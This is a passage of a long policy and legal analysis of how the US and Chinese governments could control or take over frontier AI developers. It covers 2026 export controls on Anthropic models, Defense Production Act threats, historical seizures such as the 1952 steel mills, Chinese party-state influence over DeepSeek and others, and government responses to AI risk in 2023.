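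A company that answers truthfully can continue its work. The power to require reports would still matter in a takeover, because officials who receive them regularly are less likely to learn about an intelligence explosion only after it has begun.

### Export controls and the order of June 2026

Export controls cover software and technical data as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule therefore applies within AI laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

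Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

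The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

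Letters of this kind usually concern particular foreign buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Its legal basis was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Commerce also treated the use of a model as an export, although users receive only the model's answers and not its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

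Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions. No court had to decide this before the order took effect, because Anthropic complied before objecting. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce meanwhile authorized release to specific trusted partners, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again by 1 July.

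The government had shown that it could take a leading model off the market in an evening. But it had not obtained the model or told Anthropic what to build next, and Anthropic's American staff could still use both systems internally. This limit on the government's power is important because a developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion would need its AI for research and might not care about sales. Losing its foreign researchers would probably hurt such a developer more than losing its customers.

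### Approval before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the order required no licence or advance clearance. Just Security argued that the president could not have required either without a statute, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt.

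Companies began to wait for permission anyway. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. By early August, officials had reportedly finished the framework, which they kept secret.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that developers could hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the public still did not know which models the framework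 covered or who had access to it.

The effect can fairly be called "licensing", but a developer whose model the government holds back under a secret framework has none of the standards, deadlines or appeal rights that an ordinary licensing law provides. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the government's reliance on blunt tools on the lack of a standard process. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress wrote fair rules for doing so. Nothing officials have made public would let them decide what a developer trains, as opposed to what it releases.

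### Secrecy orders and emergency economic powers

The Invention Secrecy Act allows the government to put secrecy orders on patent applications, and these orders often also stop an inventor from selling the invention to anyone but the government. An order lasts for up to a year, and the patent office can renew it. During a national emergency, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Inventors who disobey risk two years in prison. Fischer and colleagues report that 5,915 orders were in effect in 2020, but only 21 of them applied to private inventors.

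The Act is of little use for a takeover because it covers only patent applications. Fischer and colleagues expected it to fail with AI because researchers published their work online almost immediately. Leading developers have since become more secretive, but the Act is no more useful, since a company that keeps a training method secret doesn't need to patent it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is much broader. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, the government can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. The president could use it to cut a developer off from foreign customers or investors, but it would be a poor basis for running an American company. The act also exempts "informational materials", which might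 include a model's answers.

The government can confiscate property under the Act only if it belongs to foreigners involved in an attack on the United States or in armed hostilities against it. The Supreme Court has also read the Act narrowly, holding in February 2026 that the power to "regulate" imports did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts noted that no earlier president had used the Act that way. A president who cited the Act to seize an AI laboratory would face the same objection.

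### Compelled contracts and the threat to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act's stronger powers are in Title I, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's, as the Pentagon does routinely. For an AI developer, this would mean running the government's requests first when computing power was short. The president can also require a company to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has seldom used it since.

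In 2021 Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the government would apply Title I of the Defense Production Act to AI software, since the Act mostly deals with shortages of physical goods. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do so when he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted those limits removed. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened both to invoke the Act and to declare the company a supply chain risk.

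In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. One was for the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that it only wanted different terms for an existing product, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

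The second possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. This looks much more like an order for a new product, and the Act does not clearly require a company to make something it does not already supply. The regulations generally let companies refuse such orders unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could also have argued that the order violated its freedom of speech by forcing it to build a model that expressed values the company rejected.

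The second demand matters more for AGI, because a government running a laboratory would constantly be ordering things that did not yet exist. Its authority under the Act therefore becomes less certain as its orders come closer to directing the research.

The administration never tested any of this. On 27 February it apparently dropped the threat, and Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, explain that the law Hegseth seems to have used lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts. Hegseth went much further and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Those contractors include Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power.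 Endrias and Rozenshtein thought that courts would reject the designation, and compared the government's strategy to "the beginning of a partial nationalization". Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in June.

Rozenshtein had suggested that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. The threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour. OpenAI announced its own classified contract the next day, with limits it said were similar, so the Pentagon's pressure may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors.

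### Control of computing

Hastings-Woodhouse suggested that control of computing could shut down private AGI work without a seizure, which would also rely on the allocation power. The Act suits this use better than it suits retraining Claude, because chips and data centres are physical and scarce. Fischer and colleagues had already thought that the government might use the Act to get priority in private data centres.

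Under the Act, the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips might well qualify if the government were running an enormous AGI project. If it had no such project and left the chips idle, companies could argue that the stated defence need was a pretext for banning their research. The Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs would help them, since a permanent ban on private AGI development is the kind of large decision that judges increasingly expect Congress to make. Controlling computing is therefore more plausible as a way to support a government project than as a substitute for one.

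### Seizure, from the railroads to the steel mills

American presidents have taken over private companies many times, usually with permission from Congress. A law of August 1916 let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. President Wilson used it in December 1917 to take over most railroads, which could not cope with wartime traffic. In March 1918, Congress based the owners' compensation on their average income over three earlier years. The owners kept their shares and got the railroads back in March 1920.

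During the Second World War, the government seized several dozen plants, mines and other businesses, mostly because of labour disputes. In June 1941, before the United States entered the war, President Roosevelt sent troops to reopen a strikebound aircraft factory in California, although no statute clearly allowed it. Congress expressly authorized such seizures in 1943. The next year, soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his Chicago office because he would not cooperate. Existing managers usually kept running a seized business under government supervision, which would also be the easiest way to run a seized AI laboratory.

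President Truman relied on this history on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. A strike was due within hours, and Truman feared that it would leave American troops short of weapons. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he had acted unlawfully. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. No statute authorized this seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. Black also held that Truman's command of the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property at home to keep factories running.

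Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will. He placed Truman's action in the last category. Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress could provide the money to compensate the owners, so only Congress could authorize a seizure. His argument would be even stronger for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

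Two statutes allowed seizures in 1952, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. One was the Defense Production Act, which originally let the president requisition property in return for compensation. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who now argued that the rest of the Act allowed the government to seize a laboratory would be claiming a power that Congress had let expire.

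The other statute, the Selective Service Act of 1948, still allows seizure. The president can order articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and can take possession of a facility if its owner refuses to supply them. A commercial chatbot doesn't fit this description, but a model made for the Pentagon might if a court accepted that software is an "article".

The courts took 55 days to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A trial judge ruled against him within three weeks, but higher courts let the government keep the mills while it appealed. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, the final stage lasts three months, so with a similar delay a president could lose the case and still hold the laboratory for more than half of the period that mattered most. A court also could not be sure that the government had returned every copy of a model, whereas the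 government could return a steel mill in much the same condition.

Congress authorized a more recent peacetime takeover in July 2008, when it gave a regulator new powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies with private shareholders. That September, the regulator took control of both and replaced their chief executives, and the Treasury obtained the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares. The companies could not resist because they had federal charters and were close to failure. A profitable AI developer could oppose such a law in Congress much more strongly.

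### What a president could do in a week

Suppose officials tell the president that one American developer's AI now does nearly all of the company's research. The country is at peace, and the president wants the government to control the company within a week. For the table, the Defense Production Act is assumed to be in force, but Congress must renew it regularly, and the previous extension ran only through September 2026.

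| Order | Authority | Likely position a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Report all training runs and test results | Defense Production Act, Title VII | In force |
| Keep foreigners away from the model | Export control letter | In force within hours, with a stronger legal basis for weights than for ordinary use |
| Run the government's work first | Defense Production Act, priority orders | In force |
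| Reserve data centres for a government project | Defense Production Act, allocation | Companies probably in court |
| Train the model that officials want | Defense Production Act, compelled contract | Developer in court, with a good chance of delaying the order |
| Put officials in charge of the laboratory | None that clearly applies in peacetime | Possible by force, but probably unlawful |
| Take ownership, or ban private AGI work | New act of Congress | Not available |

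By Tuesday night the president could know what the developer was doing, have its products pulled from the market and have its foreign researchers cut off from the model. But the remaining staff could still have the AI improve itself. The president could send federal agents to stop them, but would then be in roughly the same legal position as Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

Even a successful contract order would bind the company but not its researchers, who could resign. The Act provides for a reserve of experts who can serve in government during an emergency, but Fischer and colleagues note that people have to apply to join it.

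The president would probably do better to negotiate. A developer that had lost its customers and many of its staff in two days might agree to a joint project, especially if its managers were frightened by what they had built. Anthropic's refusal in February shows that a company can hold out against similar threats, although the Pentagon was asking for different contract terms, not control of the laboratory.

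The president could also ask Congress for the power to take over a laboratory, and Congress can move quickly when its members are alarmed. It authorized military force three days after the September 11 attacks. A law could put officials in charge of the laboratory and remove the objection that defeated Truman, which was that he had acted without authority from Congress. The owners could sue for compensation later.

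## Whether China already controlled its technology firms

Many people in Washington assumed that Chinese technology firms already answered to the party-state, the combined system of government and Communist Party rule, and that China's leaders would therefore need nobody's permission to take over an AI developer. An American president would probably need approval from Congress. If the assumption was right, one of the two main competitors in AI was already a state, and American officials had a reason to bring their own developers under similar control.

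The assumption also mattered to people who wanted to slow AI down. If Beijing could command every Chinese developer, a single agreement with Beijing might restrain them all. Otherwise, China's leaders would have to gain control of their companies before they could keep such an agreement. Supporters of a treaty therefore had some reason to hope that Beijing already had this control, as the most worried people in Washington believed.

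### Plans, laws and party committees

AI became a higher priority for the Chinese government after March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of Go, a game that comes from China. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised the government called the match a "Sputnik moment". In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the national plan that set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

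The plan's best-known targets were for the gross output of the core AI industry, which counts sales to other businesses as well as to final customers. Officials wanted this output to grow from about 15 billion yuan in 2017 to 150 billion in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion, or roughly $150 billion, in 2030. The targets were ambitious, but China could meet all of them by selling face-scanning cameras and smart speakers, without getting much closer to AGI.

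That November the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to lead national AI platforms. It assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. People soon called these companies the "national team". The ministry added SenseTime, a facial recognition company, in 2018 and ten more firms in 2019.

Under another policy, military-civil fusion, the government pushed companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and equipment. Xi Jinping made this a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 became head of a new commission to oversee it. American officials often took the policy to mean that anything a Chinese AI company learned would reach the armed forces.

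The National Intelligence Law of June 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An agency could plausibly use it to demand a copy of a model or its users' records. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court, but a Chinese company that objected to such a demand would have little chance of winning because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

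The party also has committees inside companies, which check whether a company's operations serve the party's aims. More than 35 technology companies, including Baidu and the social media company Sina, had set up these committees in the few years before Ding wrote. Ding describes them as one of several methods the government was exploring to gain more influence over large technology companies. This suggests that officials in 2018 did not think they had enough influence.

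### How a 1% share can give control

Another method was the "special management share", a stake of about 1% that a state body holds in a private company. The stake is too small to win a shareholder vote, so its power comes from the rights the company grants with it, usually a seat on the board and a say over what the company publishes.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, is the best-known case. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake let it appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose an official with a background in internet regulation.

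The other two directors could outvote the official. But a director sees a company's plans before the public does, and colleagues at ByteDance knew that the official's former employer could suspend their apps. The share gives the state influence mainly because the state has other ways to hurt the company, and a private investor with the same seat would have had far less. By early 2023 a state fund also held 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both stakes were in businesses that publish news or video, and there is no public evidence that officials used either one to decide what AI researchers worked on.

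### The crackdown that began in 2020

Before 2020, the largest companies could sometimes refuse the government. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent were declining to give customers' loan records to a credit bureau sponsored by the central bank.

In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to raise some $34 billion in the largest share sale ever. Regulators summoned him, and the stock exchange suspended the sale two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power.

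The campaign then spread to other companies. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's apps. Didi later paid a fine of about $1.2 billion and left the New York exchange. Also in July 2021, the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, which wiped out most of the tutoring industry. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

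Few governments could have done this much to their most successful companies in under a year. The campaign had little to do with AI, since officials seem to have worried mostly about consumer lending, personal data and the influence of rich founders. By February 2025 they wanted the companies' help again, and Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders that Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, also attended. The regulators still had every power they had used against Alibaba and Didi.

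### Why Ding doubted the top-down picture

Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that China's central government gives broad signals on AI, and that ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories respond in ways that suit their own interests. Ding wanted to correct the belief that China's approach to AI was "top-down and monolithic".

The ministries were already competing. An earlier AI plan had assigned four agencies to promote the industry. The 2017 plan put a new office under one of them, the science ministry, and did not mention the other three. The number of offices involved soon rose to 15, and in December the industry ministry issued its own three-year plan. There had been a similar dispute in the early 2000s, when about 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft a national science plan. Prominent scientists disliked the control it gave bureaucrats and published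 their criticisms in a special issue of *Nature* in 2004.

Local governments also acted before receiving instructions. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared. Cities and state-owned companies set up "guidance funds" to invest public money in start-ups, with a fundraising target for 2016 of 3.3 trillion yuan, 50% more than private funds raised. But Ding found that none of the 911 guidance funds had yet sold its holdings at a profit.

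The largest companies had their own money and foreign owners. Alibaba announced in October 2017 that it would spend $15 billion on research. The South African company Naspers owned a third of Tencent, and Yahoo owned 15% of Alibaba.

The assignments given to the national team also look less like orders because each company got a field it was already working in. iFlytek had specialized in speech since 1999, Baidu had opened a self-driving platform that April, and Alibaba had been helping to manage traffic in Hangzhou since 2016. The four fields did not include large language models, which became the basis of the leading AI systems. The ministry could not have chosen DeepSeek, because Liang did not found it until 2023.

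The crackdown came after Ding wrote and weakened part of this argument, since the companies are clearly less independent than they were in 2018. The part about rival ministries and cities has held up better, because the pressure on Alibaba did nothing to resolve disagreements among officials.

### The argument that control held China back

In June 2023 Ding returned to the subject in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), a reply to American executives who had warned that regulating AI would let China get ahead. The paper argued that China was well behind, partly because of its own government.

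Chinese researchers said that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Impressive announcements had hidden the gap. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, released WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine its answers. But WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only recorded examples when it launched its chatbot Ernie in 2023.

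Chinese AI development also depended on foreign research and chips. Much Chinese work reproduced or adjusted foreign research, so progress in China would probably slow if progress abroad did. Toner and colleagues found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones.

Censorship made AI development harder. One chief executive joked that Chinese models were not allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine would suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers had no precise way to stop a model from discussing a forbidden subject. They could either make it less useful by making it cautious about all related subjects, or risk serious trouble with the authorities. The government was also introducing new rules for generative AI, and some founders were moving their companies abroad to escape regulation and find foreign investors.

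The estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models is now out of date. DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. By July 2026, GLM-5.2, from the start-up Z.ai, was close to leading American models in capability at a fraction of the cost, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Censorship evidently did less damage than Toner and colleagues expected, perhaps because a model that avoids questions about Tiananmen can still write good software. Their point about chips has held up better, since Chinese developers still depend heavily on foreign ones.

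The companies that closed the gap also fit poorly with the view that the party-state was running the work. A state-backed laboratory started early with WuDao, but a private company overtook it. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had also founded, provided all of DeepSeek's funding until 2026, as Dina (2026) notes in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

### How Hogarth, Kania and Lee read the facts

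Hogarth thought in 2018 that China was far ahead of every other country in developing a national AI strategy, and that its technology companies were "far more coupled to national policy" than British or American ones. His evidence was much like Ding's, including the assigned fields and the talk of 1% shares, but he gave more weight to what the companies and the state had in common. He also noted that Chinese local and national government was a key customer of SenseTime. Leung's history of aerospace suggests that a state gains real control over companies that depend on it as a customer, though this applies much more to a company that sells cameras to the police than to Tencent, which sells games to the public.

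Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, focused mainly on what the armed forces hoped to gain from AI. In testimony quoted by Ding, she told a US commission that they expected it to "fundamentally alter the character of warfare". Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on AlphaGo and command decisions in April 2016, a month after the match. Kania thought military-civil fusion could let the armed forces benefit from whatever private companies invented. But in a 2021 paper with Lorand Laskai, she argued that American officials overstated how far the policy had progressed and that institutional barriers still held it back.

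Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who became a technology investor in Beijing, described a competitive market in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, with Chinese founders copying and undercutting each other until only the toughest companies survived. Lee thought the 2017 plan mattered largely because ambitious local officials learned from it that AI would be good for their careers. He expected most of the profits from AI to go to American and Chinese companies. Hogarth quotes his prediction that other countries would have to bargain with whichever country, the United States or China, supplied their software, and might become its economic dependents.

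These accounts are mostly compatible, since a company can compete for customers, take money from a mayor and sell software to the army in the same year. The disagreement would become important if AGI seemed close. The companies Hogarth described as coupled to the state might then comply with it quickly, while Lee's founders might keep competing until someone stopped them. None of the three was mainly writing about that situation, and Lee doubted that AGI was coming soon.

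### The power to punish and the ability to direct

Most of the evidence for tight control shows that Chinese officials can stop a company, fine it or push out its founder. Much less shows that they can direct its research. A regulator can suspend a share sale without understanding the company's algorithms, but an official who wanted to direct AGI research would have to choose between technical approaches on which experts disagree, and notice if a laboratory only pretended to comply.

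Fear of punishment can still steer research a little, mostly by making people avoid things. Chinese developers, for example, build chatbots that avoid certain subjects without being ordered to each time. In the two years after Ant's share sale was suspended, officials had more power over technology companies than ever before, but China had no comparable product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

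DeepSeek's choice of chips is the best test so far of whether the state controlled China's technology firms. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success, Chinese authorities encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Officials influenced which chips DeepSeek tried, which apparently delayed it by months, but they seem to have accepted its decision to switch back.

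Officials have been firmer about chip purchases. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The aim was presumably to create demand for Chinese chips. That may be sensible over ten years, but a government that thought AGI was two years away would be very unlikely to deprive its best developers of computing power.

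### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in 2026

During 2026 the party-state tightened its control over who and what could leave the country. Since the start of the year, the authorities have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September they extended the limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chipmaking executives, who now need Beijing's permission even for short trips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new entry and exit rules that let officials stop engineers and founders from leaving.

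The government treated companies similarly. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved abroad. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other relocated start-ups had broken export control law. In June they issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

China may next limit foreign access to its most advanced AI models, including open-weight ones. The Straits Times reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such limits. Officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. They had settled very little by early July, and any limits might cover only future models. They were partly reacting to Anthropic's Mythos, which they feared the United States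 might use to attack Chinese software. The American government had moved in the same direction weeks earlier, when it ordered Anthropic to keep its best models from foreigners.

These measures all keep something in China, but none specifies what a developer must build. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reports that in September the internet regulator was investigating suspicions that two of the country's leading developers, the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot, had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. The inquiry suggests that the regulator did not already know what was going on inside the two companies, though another agency may have quietly allowed any such sharing.

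State funding is the most ambiguous evidence. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how public funds have reshaped technology investment. When DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026, people expected a state chip fund to lead the round. Its founder, Liang, led it instead, contributing 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, and told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making AI more intelligent (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

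The terms of that round favoured the state in one respect. Jennifer Read reports in *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* that the National AI Industry Investment Fund bought its shares directly, kept its votes and could sell at any time. The other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes in DeepSeek and could not sell for five years. The fund paid 1 billion yuan, which gave it around 0.25% of DeepSeek at the company's valuation of about 400 billion. It cannot outvote Liang. As with ByteDance, the value of the votes probably lies in the information the holder can see and in the holder's ties to the state. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

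Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese arrangement "managed pluralism", which fits this record well. Many companies compete, and Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes the competition as brutal. The state sets the limits on what companies can do and has recently made them much tighter. This is direction, in the sense used earlier. China directs people and foreign deals more than the United States does, but it is not clear that it directs research more.

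### What a Chinese state AGI project would look like

China has run a centralized weapons project before. In 1962 the party created a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai to coordinate work on the atomic bomb across ministries, the army and research institutes, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Wang Ganchang, a physicist on the project, stopped publishing, took a false name and stayed out of public view for 17 years. Outsiders could look for similar signs in AI, such as prominent researchers who stop publishing.

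| Sign of a state project | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One body under a top leader commands several developers' training runs | None; the planning agency joined the commerce ministry's meetings with developers, but the reported topics were foreign access, theft and funding |
| Leading researchers from rival companies move to one site and stop publishing | Limits on travel, but no reports of researchers leaving their employers for a state site |
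| Officials take chips from some companies to supply one effort | None; officials discouraged some purchases of foreign chips |
| The best models disappear from public use | The commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access |
| The state controls a leading developer's decisions | State investors in DeepSeek, but Liang kept control in the June round |

The government's declared priorities make such a project seem less likely. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials are focused on spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction partly to this policy and partly to constraints on the industry. If chips are the main constraint, though, the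 priorities could change once China has more of them.

State laboratories also work on AGI. One is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support. But the institute has not produced the leading Chinese models, and if the government had staked the country's future on it, it would probably have moved the best engineers from DeepSeek and Alibaba there.

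A secret project is possible, since the most serious ones would not appear in open sources, as Turchin pointed out, and China once hid Wang Ganchang for 17 years. Hiding one would be harder now, because it would need many scarce chips and people whose absence colleagues would notice. Journalists learned of the travel limits and the commerce ministry's meetings fairly quickly, from people who were not supposed to talk. They could easily miss a small classified programme, but probably not one large enough to overtake DeepSeek.

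The public evidence in late 2026 does not show a Chinese state AGI project, but it is a much weaker guide to how quickly one could begin. Chinese officials already have a list of the country's best researchers and restrict their travel abroad. American officials who wanted to gather their country's best researchers at one site would have to persuade people who were free to resign, many of them foreign citizens.

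## What governments did in 2023 and which expectations it matched

Predictions about takeover were hard to test before 2023 because few senior officials had heard a serious warning about AGI. This changed within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause their most advanced work for six months, and more than 25,000 people signed it within five weeks. On 30 May leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, said the same month that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, though he had little confidence in the estimate.

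Bostrom had expected governments to move towards monitoring and nationalizing AI projects once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be near. By June 2023 some of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, had said publicly that it might be. But an official who fully believed Hinton could still think there was time for ordinary rules.

### Meetings and promises in Washington

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House's list of participants (2023) includes the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, but nobody from the Pentagon. Officials asked the companies to be more open about their systems, find better ways to test them and protect them from attack. The executives agreed only to continue the discussions. President Biden stopped by and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according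 to Beaver County Radio's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023).

Fortune (2023) reported that the administration also announced $140 million for seven research institutes, and that top developers agreed to a public test of their systems at a hackers' convention that August. None of the money was for a government attempt to build AGI, and the total was less than a tenth of what the army spent on the Manhattan Project, even without adjusting for inflation.

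The companies went further on 21 July, when seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), the first was to "red-team" their models, which means having company staff and outside experts attack them to find weaknesses and ways to misuse them, for example in biology or hacking. The companies also promised to guard their models' weights and to share information about risks with governments and each other. Most of the commitments applied only to future models more powerful than any already on the market.

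No law required the companies to sign or allowed the White House to punish a company that broke its commitments, although regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules. Congress enacted no such rules that year. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a body that would license the most advanced models, but their proposal did not become law.

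Government testing of AI models has continued since the Biden administration, which asked for it, left office. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a new American institute test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept it open. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined the voluntary tests, though the Commerce Department took down its announcement soon after publishing it.

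### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In April 2023, Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million in initial funding, a quarter of what Google had paid for DeepMind in 2014. Ian Hogarth, appointed chair in June, had to ask DeepMind for access to its models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that month that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" for safety research.

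The promise had no legal force, and the phrase did not specify what kind of access testers would get. A tester who can only send questions to a finished model learns much less than one who can inspect its weights or test a version without safeguards. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers still had not let the British test new models before release. Cooperation later improved, and that November the British and American institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on an Anthropic model before its release.

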